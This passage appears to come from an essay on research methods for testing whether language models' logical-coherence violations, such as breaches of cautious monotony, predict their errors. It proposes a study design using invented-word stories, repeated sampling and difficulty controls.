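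The diabetes study gives some contrary evidence. For every model except GPT-4o, the probability calculated by Bayes' theorem predicted the diagnosis better than the model's own second answer. Even the first answer, based on fewer measurements, was usually better than the second. Replacing an incoherent answer with a coherent one reduced the error, but the Bayesian calculation combines three of the model's answers, so some of the gain may come from using more answers rather than from coherence.

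### A study that would settle the question

To find out whether a violation predicts an error, we have to compare answers from the same model. Pal and colleagues come closest to doing this. All their models kept correct answers more often than wrong ones when a user challenged them, so an answer that a model gives up is more likely to be wrong than one it keeps. But a user who says "your answer is incorrect" isn't stating a fact that the model already expected.

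The comparison can mislead because every violation must, as a matter of logic, contain at least one error. In the earlier example, a coherent model's random slips produced about 45 violations in 475 cases. Suppose the model is right about every story apart from those slips, so Fep is torbid in half of the stories and not torbid in the other half. The model's original answer that Fep is torbid is then wrong in 5% of the 475 cases but in half of the violations.

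The evaluator would get the same figures, and so the same warning, by asking the original question again without the form, because the model's real answer is the same either way. If Fep really were torbid in every story, the original answer would be right in every violation, and the slip would always come after the form. So a study has to show that violations predict errors better than repetition does, and it needs both stories where Fep is torbid and stories where it isn't.

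The stories should use invented words and exact percentages, so that a program can calculate the correct answers. The evaluator could ask whether each conclusion is at least 90% likely, and choose percentages either above 97% or below 80%. If at least 97% of daxes are mippy and at least 97% are torbid, then at least 96.9% of mippy daxes are torbid. This is well above the 90% threshold, so the answer key would always satisfy cautious monotony.

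She should ask each question ten times in separate conversations, then use five of the answers to identify violations and the other five to measure errors. Otherwise a single slip could count as both a violation and an error. She should also ask other questions about the same stories, for which a violation doesn't logically guarantee an error.

Difficult stories will produce more violations and more errors, even if violations don't help predict errors among equally difficult stories. To allow for this, she can measure how often other models get each story wrong, ask the model how confident it is, and repeat questions to see how stable its answers are. She can then compare stories that match on all three measures. If the model still makes more errors on the stories where it breaks the rule, violations help predict errors that these easier checks would miss. She still needs the control that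 repeats a known fact.

To compare models, she would then need a few dozen with similar scores on unrelated tests, to see whether those with more violations make more errors on new stories. To find out whether coherence improves accuracy, she could train some copies of a model to be consistent, without showing them the correct answers, and compare their accuracy on new topics with that of copies given the same amount of other training.

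The main obstacle is that good models may rarely break the rule. If the violation rate is 1%, collecting 100 violations takes about 10,000 stories that meet the rule's conditions. A program can write that many, but they must be hard enough that the model gets some wrong.
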